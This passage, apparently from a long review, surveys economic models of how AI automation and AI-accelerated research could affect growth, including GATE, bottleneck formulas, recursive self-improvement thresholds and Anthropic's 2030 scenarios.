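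The rise is a one-time gain, so growth slows again unless AI moves on to further tasks. GDP would rise more slowly than the labour contribution until investment in buildings and equipment caught up. Automating the same 30% of tasks over twenty years would add at most about 4.6% a year, so the 20% figure depends heavily on how fast automation happens.

Epoch AI's researchers leave out progress in technologies other than AI, even though such progress would raise growth. They also assume that software alone can replace people in every task. Much physical work needs robots, so this assumption makes growth arrive too early in the model. In their launch post, they recommend treating the results as a description of how the process might work, without relying on the exact numbers.

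### Energy and materials

Before Epoch AI built GATE, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, reviewed the arguments on both sides. They give three reasons why growth could become about ten times as fast:

- AI workers would bring back increasing returns to scale, in which doubling all inputs more than doubles output. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas. Population no longer grows in step with output, but the number of AI workers could.
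- The AI workforce could grow very quickly.
- Automating many tasks within a short period would raise output sharply, as in the example of 30% of tasks.

Erdil and Besiroglu then examine nine counterarguments and find that none decisively rules out explosive growth. They consider such growth plausible if AI can replace people in most work, but they think high confidence would be a mistake, partly because of uncertainty about regulation and about inputs that are hard to increase quickly, such as land, energy and capital.

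Trammell and Korinek point out that human energy use is less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth's surface. If energy use rose in step with output, growth of 18% a year would exhaust this margin in about 51 years, and growth of 30% in about 32 years. On this basis, energy would prevent explosive growth from continuing for centuries, but the total supply would not limit a ten-year forecast.

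Over ten years, the harder problem is building power stations and grids fast enough. Trammell and Korinek note that economists usually find other inputs can do little to replace energy in the short run but more in the long run. An electricity shortage would therefore slow a boom most in its early years. GATE includes limits on energy and extra costs for fast construction, but its default run still gives 23% growth in 2027, so these limits are probably too weak.

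The argument about minerals and land is similar. Korinek and Suh tried a version of their model in which a resource in fixed supply earns 10% of all income. Growth eventually stops, and wages fall even in the business-as-usual scenario. But this version has no improvement in technology apart from automation. Trammell and Korinek include it, and their formula for an economy in which machines do all the work is:

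growth of output = growth of technology ÷ share of income that goes to fixed resources

They put the resource share below 5% today. Under full automation, if the share is 5% and technology improves by 1% a year, output grows by 20% a year. If the share is 10%, output grows by 10% a year. In today's economy, where the supply of workers limits production and workers earn about two-thirds of income, the same improvement in technology gives growth of 1.5% a year.

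The formula works only if the resource share stays constant. If machines cannot make up for scarce resources, the share rises as machines multiply, and growth slows to the rate at which people learn to get more from each unit of land or metal. Trammell and Korinek expect a substantial period of accelerating growth before that happens. They also expect few permanent shortages of the rare-earth metals that electronics require, because these metals exist in low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, and mining them mainly takes energy.

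In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) object that explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment. Output is closely tied to the use of energy and materials, and they argue that better technology does not break the link. When a factory becomes more efficient, its owners usually produce more instead of using less energy and material. O'Neill and colleagues expect the scale of an explosively growing economy to outweigh any savings from efficiency.

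Their argument is mainly that such growth would do harm, and it does not show that it is impossible. The argument could still affect GDP if governments acted on it. O'Neill and colleagues propose caps on resource use, and a cap that governments enforced worldwide would act like the fixed resource in Korinek and Suh's model.

### Regulation and investors

Governments could also restrict automation directly. Korinek and Suh suggest that societies may want human judges, priests and lawmakers even when machines could do the work. With enough such jobs, wages could keep growing after full automation becomes possible. Slowing automation would also help workers, but the country would give up a growing share of its output. The main reply to the objection is that this loss would increase pressure to lift the restrictions as machines improved. But workers who expected their pay to fall by more than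 half would have a strong reason to defend the restrictions.

The size of the effect is hard to estimate. IMF staff, in a study that Cunningham summarises, find that rules on occupations, AI safety and data privacy could cut Europe's productivity gains from AI by over 30% if they halved AI's usefulness in the areas they cover. A proportional cut would reduce growth of 18% to about 13%. Growth would return to ordinary rates only if most large countries adopted rules that kept people necessary in much of the economy.

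A more immediate problem for GATE is that actual investment is far below the model's $25 trillion. The largest commitment that Potlogea and Ho mention is $500 billion for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, which is 2% of that amount. Goldman Sachs now expects US spending on AI hardware to rise by more than $500 billion in a single year, but the gap is still very wide. Potlogea and Ho consider several explanations: AI companies may capture little of the benefit they create, investors may expect regulation or high taxes, and some tasks, especially physical ones, may be expensive to automate.

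Potlogea and Ho only partly closed the gap between the model's initial investment and actual spending. Limiting how much AI companies benefit from their own research hardly changed the initial investment. Adding uncertainty about how much AI can automate lowered it from 24% to about 15% of world output, still far above actual spending. They conclude that the world is probably investing too little in AI, though they admit that investors may see flaws in the model. Flaws in the model deserve at least as much weight as an explanation, because the default run also gives growth rates that its own builders reject. Low spending is weaker evidence against full automation later, since investors may doubt that they would be the ones to profit.

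Trammell and Korinek find no sign of the change in the economic data either. In a 2021 study, the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs such as faster growth or a sharply rising share of computers in investment, and found none. One of Trammell and Korinek has since extended his analysis to 2025, with the same result. But if AI speeds up research before it takes over production, there might be very little warning in the data.

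## The Davidson model of AI speeding up research

Research makes up only about 3% of the economy, according to Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). Under Hulten's theorem, halving the cost of research would raise productivity once, by 1.5%. The theorem misses most of the effect, because research produces ideas that all firms can use at the same time and keep using. AI that speeds up research could therefore raise growth for longer, and AI that improves AI could make growth accelerate. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek have worked out the conditions for this acceleration. In one of their simulations, output becomes infinite within six years.

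### The equation for new ideas

Economists have used roughly the same equation for research since the 1990s. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes it as:

yearly improvement in technology = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the level of technology, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, represents diminishing returns to more researchers. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers only double the pace of progress, because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β represents ideas getting harder to find. For example, AI researchers could remove duplicated text from their training data only once.

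Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of technology = δ × R^λ ÷ A^β

As technology improves, growth slows unless research effort rises fast enough. Growth stays steady when technology doubles λ/β times for each doubling of research effort. The ratio λ/β is the return to research.

Suppose that λ is 1 and β is 2, and that technology grows by 2% a year because research effort grows by 4%. If AI then doubles every researcher's productivity once, growth jumps to 4% but falls to 3% after ten years and 2.1% after fifty. Technology ends up 41% above its old path, which is a level effect. The permanent extra percentage point in *Machines of Mind* would therefore require AI to keep making researchers more productive.

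### When AI does the research

AI could supply that continuing increase. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed, R rises in step with A, and the equation becomes:

growth rate of technology = constant × A^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, because a doubling of research effort then yields more than one doubling of technology, and each doubling of technology doubles research effort again. The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes a year.

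| Return to research | Months for each of the first four doublings | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | Growth keeps slowing |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Growth stays steady |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | Technology becomes infinite after about 41 months |

Economists call the last case a singularity. In practice, growth would accelerate until something outside the equation stopped it, because no real quantity can become infinite.

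A feedback loop alone does not produce this result. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that better computer chips run better chip-design tools. Even so, chip makers have needed ever more research effort to keep improving chips at the same pace.

For AI software, the return is close to the dividing line. By a widely used estimate, the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, so efficiency triples. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that research inputs have also roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of 1. But they also list estimates of efficiency growth ranging from 1.5 times a year in small models to 10 times when they count every kind of improvement. With the same growth in inputs, the return could range from about 0.4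 to 2.1, which covers every row of the table.

Tadepalli objects to treating research effort as a single quantity, because this implies enough first-year computer science students could outdo one of the field's best researchers. He separates AI's capability, the share of research tasks it can do, from its efficiency, the amount of research each chip produces on those tasks. Growth accelerates only if both have a return above 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit research. If only capability improves, the same chips must cover more tasks.

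Davidson estimates a return of 3.45 for capability, based on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and 1.07 for efficiency, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. Growth accelerates in 49% of his simulations, from 0% in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments, and a shortage of chips could only lower the odds of acceleration.

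### Several research sectors at once

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, apply the idea equation to several sectors, including AI software, computer hardware and ordinary goods. The sectors affect one another through two loops:

- In the technological loop, progress in one sector speeds up research in others. Better software supplies more AI researchers, some of them design better chips, and better chips run more AI researchers.
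- In the economic loop, AI raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and more research.

Growth is explosive, which here means ever-accelerating, when the combined strength of the loops overcomes diminishing returns. Davidson and colleagues express this with a table of numbers, M. As Cunningham and colleagues restate it, each entry is the percentage by which one input's yearly increase rises when the stock of another input is 1% larger. Growth accelerates when:

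ρ(M) > 1

Here ρ(M) is the dominant eigenvalue of M, which measures the combined strength of all the loops. In an invented example, a 1% improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.6% and chip research by 0.5%, and a 1% improvement in chips speeds up chip research by 0.6% and software research by 0.5%. Growth in either sector alone would slow down, because 0.6 is below 1. When both improve by 1%, research in each speeds up by 1.1%, so growth accelerates.

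In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues state the same condition in terms of money. Growth is explosive when every dollar the economy spends on running AI models eventually returns more than a dollar of output. Testing this requires labour's share of income, the return to research in each technology sector and the share of tasks that AI does in each sector.

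- If AI took over the same share of tasks in every sector, including research, 8% would be enough to double the long-run growth rate.
- A share of 13% would be enough for explosive growth, so the effect rises steeply between the two thresholds.
- Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in the production of goods, because ideas in hardware have become harder to find much more slowly than in other sectors.

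The main forecasts built on Hulten's theorem do not reach the 13% threshold. Acemoglu expects firms to automate about 5% of work within ten years, which is below both thresholds. Aghion and Bunel's main estimate is that AI saves 40% of the labour in 30% of tasks, or about 12% of the work, which is above the first threshold and just short of the second.

Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, has estimated the odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself. Its estimates, which are judgements, are about 50% for software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. Producing more chips has the highest odds but is among the slowest loops, because companies have to build factories first.

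### The six-year simulation

In the simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of tasks in the rest of the economy, and growth reaches a singularity within six years. The six years start when AI has taken over software research, so the simulation does not predict the date of the singularity. Davidson and colleagues call the simulation an illustrative, back-of-the-envelope calculation.

The result depends on the return to software research, which could be well above or below 1, and on the assumed 5%. It also depends on how well AI's output in some tasks can make up for human work in others. Davidson and colleagues use an elasticity of substitution of exactly one, so if AI does 13% of tasks and its output in them grows a millionfold, total output grows about sixfold. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the same human effort in the other tasks, total output would grow by at most 15%.

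Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important. They show that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to offset the bottlenecks, which makes the speed of automation another uncertain input. They note that an economy barely past the threshold could take many decades to reach a singularity.

The simulation also depends on companies building chips and data centres quickly. Cunningham and colleagues report that at least 20 US data centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

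Korinek, a co-author of both this paper and the 18% forecast, now works at the Anthropic Institute, part of a company that would benefit from faster AI progress. According to the column, he did the research while at the University of Virginia.

### Bottlenecks within a research field

Benjamin Jones also starts from an equation for new ideas, but he divides research into many tasks, some done by people and some by machines. The pace of progress then depends on the share of tasks machines do, how well they do them, and how much the slowest tasks hold back the rest. His main examples use an elasticity of 0.5, the typical value in an earlier study he co-wrote of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, although that study varied the people doing research rather than the machines.

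The next table shows how much faster a field would progress on the same budget if machines did half its tasks, assuming a third of its spending now goes on machines and other non-labour costs.

| Change | Pace of progress (today = 1) |
|---|---|
| AI becomes infinitely productive in half of today's machine tasks | 1.44 |
| Machines become infinitely productive in all of today's machine tasks | 2.25 |
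| Machines take over every human task but get no better | 2.25 |
| Machines become infinitely productive and take over 25% of human tasks | 4 |
| Machines become infinitely productive and take over 90% of human tasks | 225 |

The last two rows differ so much because the human share of tasks affects the pace in two ways. If people do half as many tasks, they can spend twice as long on each, and half as many slow tasks hold back research, so the pace quadruples. For a tenfold speed-up, machines would have to take over about half of human research tasks even if they were infinitely productive. If they took over 80%, being ten times as productive as today's machines would be enough.

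Jones cites his own field, economics, as evidence that bottlenecks are strong. A computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economists do not understand the economy thousands of times better. He expects AI to help most in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics or software design, and less in fields that depend on experiments, such as drug development or particle physics.

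AI research may be closer to the second group than it appears. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If AI researchers cannot replace those experiments, adding more researchers would mostly make the wait for chips longer.

Jones's results do not rule out a singularity, because he takes AI's abilities as given rather than letting faster research improve them. He measures the speed-up at the moment AI improves, and expects it to shrink later as ideas get harder to find. His results also suggest that those of Davidson and colleagues' simulation depend heavily on the assumption that software research is fully automated. If people kept even a tenth of their present research tasks, the speed-up would have a limit.

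### Whether the loop is strong enough today

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Davidson's co-author Halperin, ask whether AI progress would now accelerate without more researchers or chips. They express the condition as a product:

return to research × gain in research effort per unit of AI capability × gain in capability from better software > 1

They put the return at 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, and estimate the last term at 6.5. AI progress would therefore sustain its own acceleration if one more point on the index raised research effort by about 15%. Two recent Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, differ by one point.

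They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster, and the release of Opus 4.8. Anthropic staff reported working four times as fast with AI, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain, the top of the range in METR's survey of technical workers, would be about 4% per point.

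The threshold is as uncertain as the return to research. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold, and research inputs still triple, the threshold falls to about 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough for AI progress to accelerate on its own. With a twofold gain in speed, the loop would be too weak even under the tenfold estimate. Most combinations of the published estimates, but not all, therefore imply that AI progress is not yet accelerating on its own.

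A separate calculation in the paper also supports the "not yet" answer. If laboratories spend their research money efficiently, the gain in research effort per point equals the share of that money they spend on running AI researchers, multiplied by 0.15 to 0.3. For the gain to reach 15%, that share would have to be at least half. No laboratory publishes how much it spends on running AI researchers, but Cunningham and colleagues think the amount is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments.

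The 9% is also an average over more than a year, so the recent figure could be higher. Cunningham and colleagues expect each new point of capability to help researchers more than the last, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### What the laboratories report

The fourfold speed-up comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff, which the company published with its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026. Anthropic also reports that the lines of code each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article on the company's figures, Claude now writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company released a preview of its coding agent.

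Anthropic found that Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for its 2025 models. This result bears more directly on Jones's question of which human tasks AI can take over, because choosing what to try next is one of the harder parts of research to automate.

OpenAI's figures mostly describe spending. In July 2026 it reported that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, so it could still be small. An OpenAI chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows the median researcher using about $600 worth of coding agents a day in late August, up from almost nothing in February. At that rate, a researcher would use about $150,000 worth over 250 working days.

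All of these figures are self-reported by companies that sell the tools they describe. They also measure activity, spending or opinion rather than how fast AI improves. The developers in METR's first trial badly misjudged their own speed, and most of the extra code in the GitHub data never reached finished releases. An eightfold rise in code could therefore mean only a small rise in the pace of research.

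### From faster AI research to GDP

Economic growth might not accelerate even if AI progress began to accelerate by itself. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve AI, from broad ones, which help people produce other things. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. It would occur mainly in tasks where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, while progress elsewhere could stay slow. A growth forecast based on narrow capabilities would then be too high.

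A narrow acceleration might also end quickly. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using half the chips, and AI improves one of them until it needs almost none. Training then becomes only about twice as efficient, and progress slows again unless AI can improve the other process too. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit in an orchard. If the robots cannot reach any higher, the harvest jumps once and then depends on people again.

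## Bottlenecks and the case against double-digit growth

A whole economy can reach the same kind of limit as AI research if cheap AI output cannot substitute for the work people still do. Economists who expect very capable AI but single-digit growth rely mainly on this argument. Its strength depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks and on how quickly machines take over new tasks.

### The bottleneck formula

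Suppose a journey takes ten hours, three by train and seven on foot. An infinitely fast train would cut it to seven hours, so a traveller could make 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as many journeys in the same time. An economy in which the elasticity between tasks is one half behaves in the same way. If AI does some tasks and people do the rest, output follows this rule, where a and b are constants:

1 ÷ total output = a ÷ output of AI's tasks + b ÷ output of people's tasks

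In a competitive market, each term's share of the right-hand side equals that group's share of GDP. If AI's share is s and AI becomes infinitely productive, its term disappears and the right-hand side shrinks to 1 − s times its old value, so total output becomes 1/(1 − s) times as large.

If AI became infinitely productive in the 4.6% of the economy that Acemoglu expects it to affect, output would rise by about 5%. The gain would be 43% if AI did so in 30% of the economy, and output would double at 50%. Spread over ten years, these gains would add about 0.5, 3.6 and 7.2 percentage points to annual growth. To lift growth from 2% to 10% for a decade, AI would have to become infinitely productive in about 53% of the economy.

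Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, derive the formula for any elasticity σ below one. Both are economists at Stanford, and Charles Jones is a different person from Benjamin Jones, who studied bottlenecks in research. Their formula is:

new output ÷ old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The table shows how many times larger output becomes when AI is infinitely productive in a given share of the economy.

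| Elasticity | 4.6% of the economy | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.02 | 1.17 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.43 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.15 | 2.9 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 25 | 512 |
| 1 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

When the elasticity is high, output approaches its limit very slowly, so the limit is a poor guide to growth over a single decade. If AI became ten times as productive in 30% of the economy, output would rise to 1.37 times its old level at an elasticity of 0.5, 1.9 times at 0.9 and 2 times at 1. Spread over ten years, these gains would add between 3 and 7 percentage points to annual growth.

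Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to two cases, using an elasticity of 0.3. Software makes up about 2% of GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by less than 1%. If AI did all cognitive work, which they put at half of all labour and a third of GDP, GDP would rise by 18%.

The formula holds the output of all other tasks constant, so it leaves out what displaced workers would produce in other jobs. If everyone who did cognitive work moved to the remaining human tasks, and did them as well as the people already there, the gain would be about 48% instead of 18%. Few accountants could become good nurses or electricians within a year, so the lower figure is the better short-run estimate.

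### Evidence on the elasticity

Jones and Tonetti base their value of 0.3 for the elasticity between tasks on studies of a related quantity, the elasticity between capital and labour. They cite a survey of earlier estimates by Gechert and colleagues, which gives a mean of 0.3, and newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 by Young and 0.5 to 0.7 by Oberfield and Raval. These are upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because when machines get cheaper, firms both use more of them in tasks that machines already do and automate new tasks. Automating new tasks raises the elasticity between capital and labour above the elasticity between tasks.

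If AI became infinitely productive in 30% of the economy, output would rise by 17% at an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 and by 130% at 0.7.

The share of US business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, even though computers became far more powerful and widespread. If cheap computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have grown, so the fall suggests an elasticity of substitution below one. But the share can grow for some years when firms find many new uses for a technology, as it did in the 1990s, and the data end before the surge in AI investment of 2025 and 2026.

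Estimates of the elasticity of substitution for particular kinds of work are also low, such as the 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues found between AI-written code and the human work that follows it. But there may be no single number for the whole economy. *GATE* uses a constant value of about 0.6, which Epoch AI's researchers describe as a strong simplification because how AI and people complement each other is likely to vary and to change over time.

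In Jones and Tonetti's model, a machine can completely replace a person in any task it can do. The low elasticity is between tasks, not between people and machines, so more software does not make up for a shortage of nurses.

### What past automation implies

If better machines add little while they do the same tasks, long-run growth has to come from machines taking over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti tested this on US data, splitting TFP growth into two parts:

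TFP growth = improvement of people and other sources + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

Improvement here means the yearly increase in what a worker or machine produces in the same task. In US private business from 1950 to 2023, TFP grew by 1.2% a year and capital's share averaged 35%. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Multiplying that gap by capital's share gives at least about 1.3 points, which is more than total TFP growth, so the other part of the formula comes to −0.1 points at most.

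Jones and Tonetti suggest that people have hardly become better at individual tasks in 70 years. They compare a college graduate today with one from 1950, both writing essays or doing matrix algebra without a computer, and doubt that today's graduate would do much better.

As machines improve, the tasks they do become cheap and take up a smaller share of spending, so further improvement matters less. The tasks people still do remain expensive, and because labour improves slowly, they hold growth back. Jones and Tonetti calculate that the economy would have lost 87% of its TFP growth since 1950 if firms had never used machines for more tasks than they did that year, even with all the later improvements in those machines.

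Firms switch a task to a machine when the machine and the worker cost the same, so the switch brings no gain at first. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving.

The weakest input is the share of tasks that machines had taken over at each date. Jones and Tonetti asked Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches and summarises sources, to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over. The share for private business rises from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. If the true rate were half as high, the estimated gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1.

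With an elasticity of 0.5 instead of 0.3, the formula implies that people and all other sources of productivity got worse by at least 0.9% a year, which is hard to believe. Either the elasticity is lower than 0.5 or the AI tool overestimated the speed of automation.

Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary, and the estimates have already changed. The February abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), put the gap between machines and people at 5 points or more across industries, while the March version puts it at 3 or more. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), which summarizes a February talk by Jones and Tonetti, attributes "around half" of past growth to automation. That is closer to the March results for cars, shops and software, where the calculation starts in 1987, than to the 87% for private business.

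### How fast growth accelerates

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti added research to the model. Part of each year's output pays for research, which improves machines. Better machines take over more tasks in both production and research, so automation speeds up. Ideas quickly get harder to find, with a return to research of only one third. They ran the model with machines improving as fast as in US private business, and again with all machines improving as fast as in the computer industry. The growth rates are for output per person.

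| | As in private business | As in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people, points a year | 3.6 | 9.5 |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| Long run | 19% a year | infinite output before 2060 |

In the first case, output per person in 2060 is only 13% above its old trend. The 19% is too far in the future to matter for a ten-year forecast.

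The second case looks more relevant, but its timeline is already outdated. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice what the United States has achieved since. Growth then takes about twenty years to approach 10%, so an economy that began to follow this path in 2026 would near that rate around 2046.

Both long-run results assume that no task needs people forever. If people always had to do 3% of tasks, growth would eventually fall to 0.5% a year, the rate at which the model assumes people improve. Jones and Tonetti's examples include running a kindergarten class and helping a confused patient with dementia through the night. In the private-business case, the paths with and without permanent human tasks are almost identical for 75 years, so how fast machines take over the tasks they can do matters much more for the next decade than whether they can ever do everything.

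The model also gives a simple rule for that speed. As long as capital's share of income stays constant:

growth of output per person ≈ improvement of people + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)

The automation rate is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. At the historical rate of 1.7% and an elasticity of 0.3, automation adds 2.4 percentage points to annual growth, which is roughly the growth the United States has had. If people improve by 0.5% a year, growth of 10% requires an automation rate of almost 7%, four times the historical rate. The number of tasks that people do would then halve in about ten years. In the computer industry, one of the fastest to automate, the rate was 4.2%.

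Jones draws a similar conclusion in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), an essay about AI that could do every human task. He thinks growth may well accelerate, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the tasks that limit it. In the version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Jones points out that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desktop computers as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can do matrix algebra almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which problem to solve.

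### Five conditions for double-digit growth

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's abilities are already growing explosively. They also accept that a standard textbook model can produce double-digit growth once machines replace labour. They doubt that the conditions for it will hold within 10 to 15 years. All five would have to:

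1. AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending a lot on what AI produces. Spending does not shift to goods and services that still depend on people or on scarce physical inputs.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.
5. Technology advances explosively because AI automates research.

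They suggest growth of 4% to 5% a year as a more reasonable baseline. They stress that this is very uncertain and not a forecast, although they have bet money against growth of 15% or more before 2034. They ask readers to first estimate how much richer a country will be in 15 years, then calculate the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time means growing 4.7% a year, and becoming ten times as rich means growing 16.6% a year.

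Even in the baseline, where output doubles in 15 years, AI has to contribute a lot. Ordinary growth of 2% a year raises output by 35% over that period, and AI has to raise it by nearly 50% from there. By the bottleneck formula, if the elasticity is 0.5 and no displaced workers move to new jobs, that is the gain from AI doing all cognitive work with infinite productivity.

Better technology may never satisfy the condition about spending. Imas predicts in *What will be scarce?* that a growing share of spending will go to a "relational sector", where part of a product's value is that a particular person made or provided it. A robot that plays the violin perfectly does not replace a concert if the audience comes to hear a person. Workers would move into this sector, he argues, much as 40% of the American workforce once left farms for factories and offices. But this prediction depends on people's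 tastes, and they may care less about who provides a service once the alternative is much cheaper.

The condition about cyberattacks follows from the same view of production. If an economy depends on its weakest part, damaging one part can be very costly. Jones therefore warns that bottlenecks may speed up AI's risks while slowing its benefits, for example if someone used an AI system to break into the financial system or a virology laboratory.

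The condition about research is less necessary than the others, because a fully automated economy can grow by 10% a year without new technology if people save enough and machines are productive enough. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a forum post that uses US data on what each industry buys from the others, estimates that a fully automated economy could double in about a year with existing production methods. This is an upper limit that assumes the economy is concentrated in the industries that build more machines.

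A list of conditions that must all hold can also make an outcome seem less likely than it is. If each of the five had a 60% chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be only 8%. But they aren't independent, because AI that could quickly automate the whole economy could probably automate research too, and high returns would encourage firms to invest. The combined chance would be closer to that of the least likely condition, which is probably fast automation or continued spending on automated goods.

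### Whether automation can outrun the bottlenecks

The main reply is that AI will take over tasks faster than past machines did. The literature review in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones and Tonetti's result with that of Davidson and colleagues, who find that growth can become infinite despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The rule for the automation rate shows that the two results are compatible. Bottlenecks reduce the growth from each newly automated task, but fast enough automation makes up for it.

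Epoch AI's model shows the same effect. Automating 30% of tasks in four years, or about 9% a year, produces growth of more than 20% at an elasticity of 0.6. This differs from Jones and Tonetti's 2.5% growth in 2075 mainly because Epoch AI's model automates tasks faster.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, accepts much of his reasoning but expects automation to come sooner, raising growth to at least 30% by 2040. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also identifies bottlenecks as the main reason AI researchers and economists disagree. A historical rate of automation is a sensible starting point for someone who sees AI as the next in a line of machines, but a poor one for someone who expects a single technology to learn most office work within a few years.

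Others argue that AI and robots could remove the remaining bottlenecks, including the physical ones. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, a forum comment, argues that the need for skilled labour can limit the supply of complex machines even when rare materials or slow processes seem to be the cause. An MRI scanner, for example, is expensive largely because its magnet requires specialised equipment that manufacturers build in small numbers with a lot of skilled labour. If AI and robots supplied that labour cheaply, the scanner would become cheap too. The comment adds that solar panels generate as much energy as was used to make them in about a year, which would still allow growth far above 30%. The argument is persuasive for the cost of equipment, but it depends on robots that can do skilled manual work, and it does not cover the time needed to get permits, build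 factories and connect power lines.

Restrepo, an economist at Yale, gives the long-run version of this reply. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which is necessary for growth to continue, from supplementary work, which is not. In his model of an economy with AGI, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, and long-run growth depends on the growth of computing power. People may keep some supplementary jobs without slowing growth. Moll and Imas make no claim about 2080 or 2100, so they could accept Restrepo's argument and still expect single-digit growth until 2040.

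Some critics reply that the models that predict explosive growth are fragile even with full automation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* points out that if doubling all machines slightly less than doubles output, growth eventually slows to ordinary rates. That slowdown may take a very long time, however. Suppose doubling the machines multiplies output by 1.93 instead of 2. In the earlier example of a fully automated economy that grows by 10% a year, the rate would still be about 7% after the stock of machines had grown a hundredfold, which would take more than fifty years.

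In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that people's ability to verify AI's work will limit growth once intelligence is cheap. The cost of doing a task with AI falls quickly, but the cost of checking the result depends on human time, so better AI would make this bottleneck worse. They consider it risky to use AI to check AI because both systems may miss the same errors.

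The software company that He and colleagues studied responded to this problem by having people review a smaller share of the code. Firms can evidently remove a checking bottleneck this way, and Catalini and colleagues expect many to do so, because the firm gains at once and others bear much of the risk. GDP counts what customers pay for, including work that later proves faulty, so a shortage of human checking might reduce measured growth much less than it reduces the real benefit.

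## Anthropic's three scenarios for the US economy in 2030

Charles Jones expects bottlenecks to delay very fast growth, while Anton Korinek's model of full automation gives growth of 18% a year. In September 2026 the two economists and their colleagues published a joint model, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, through the Anthropic Institute. They calculate US GDP at the start of 2030 under three sets of assumptions about AI, which put it 1.6%, 8.3% or 32.4% higher than it would be without AI. They attach no probabilities to these scenarios and do not offer them as predictions. The online version, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, lets readers enter their own assumptions.

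### Jobs as bundles of tasks

In the model, each job is a bundle of tasks. In Anthropic's example, AI might chart a nurse's patients and order supplies without her, and help her draft discharge instructions. She would still bathe patients, and she might gain a new task, such as reviewing care plans that AI proposes. AI spreads gradually within each task, so it may chart patients in one hospital while nurses still do it in another.

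Korinek and colleagues divide workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, employ 62% of US workers. AI affects only these, and all other jobs change only because the economy around them does. The user sets five inputs:

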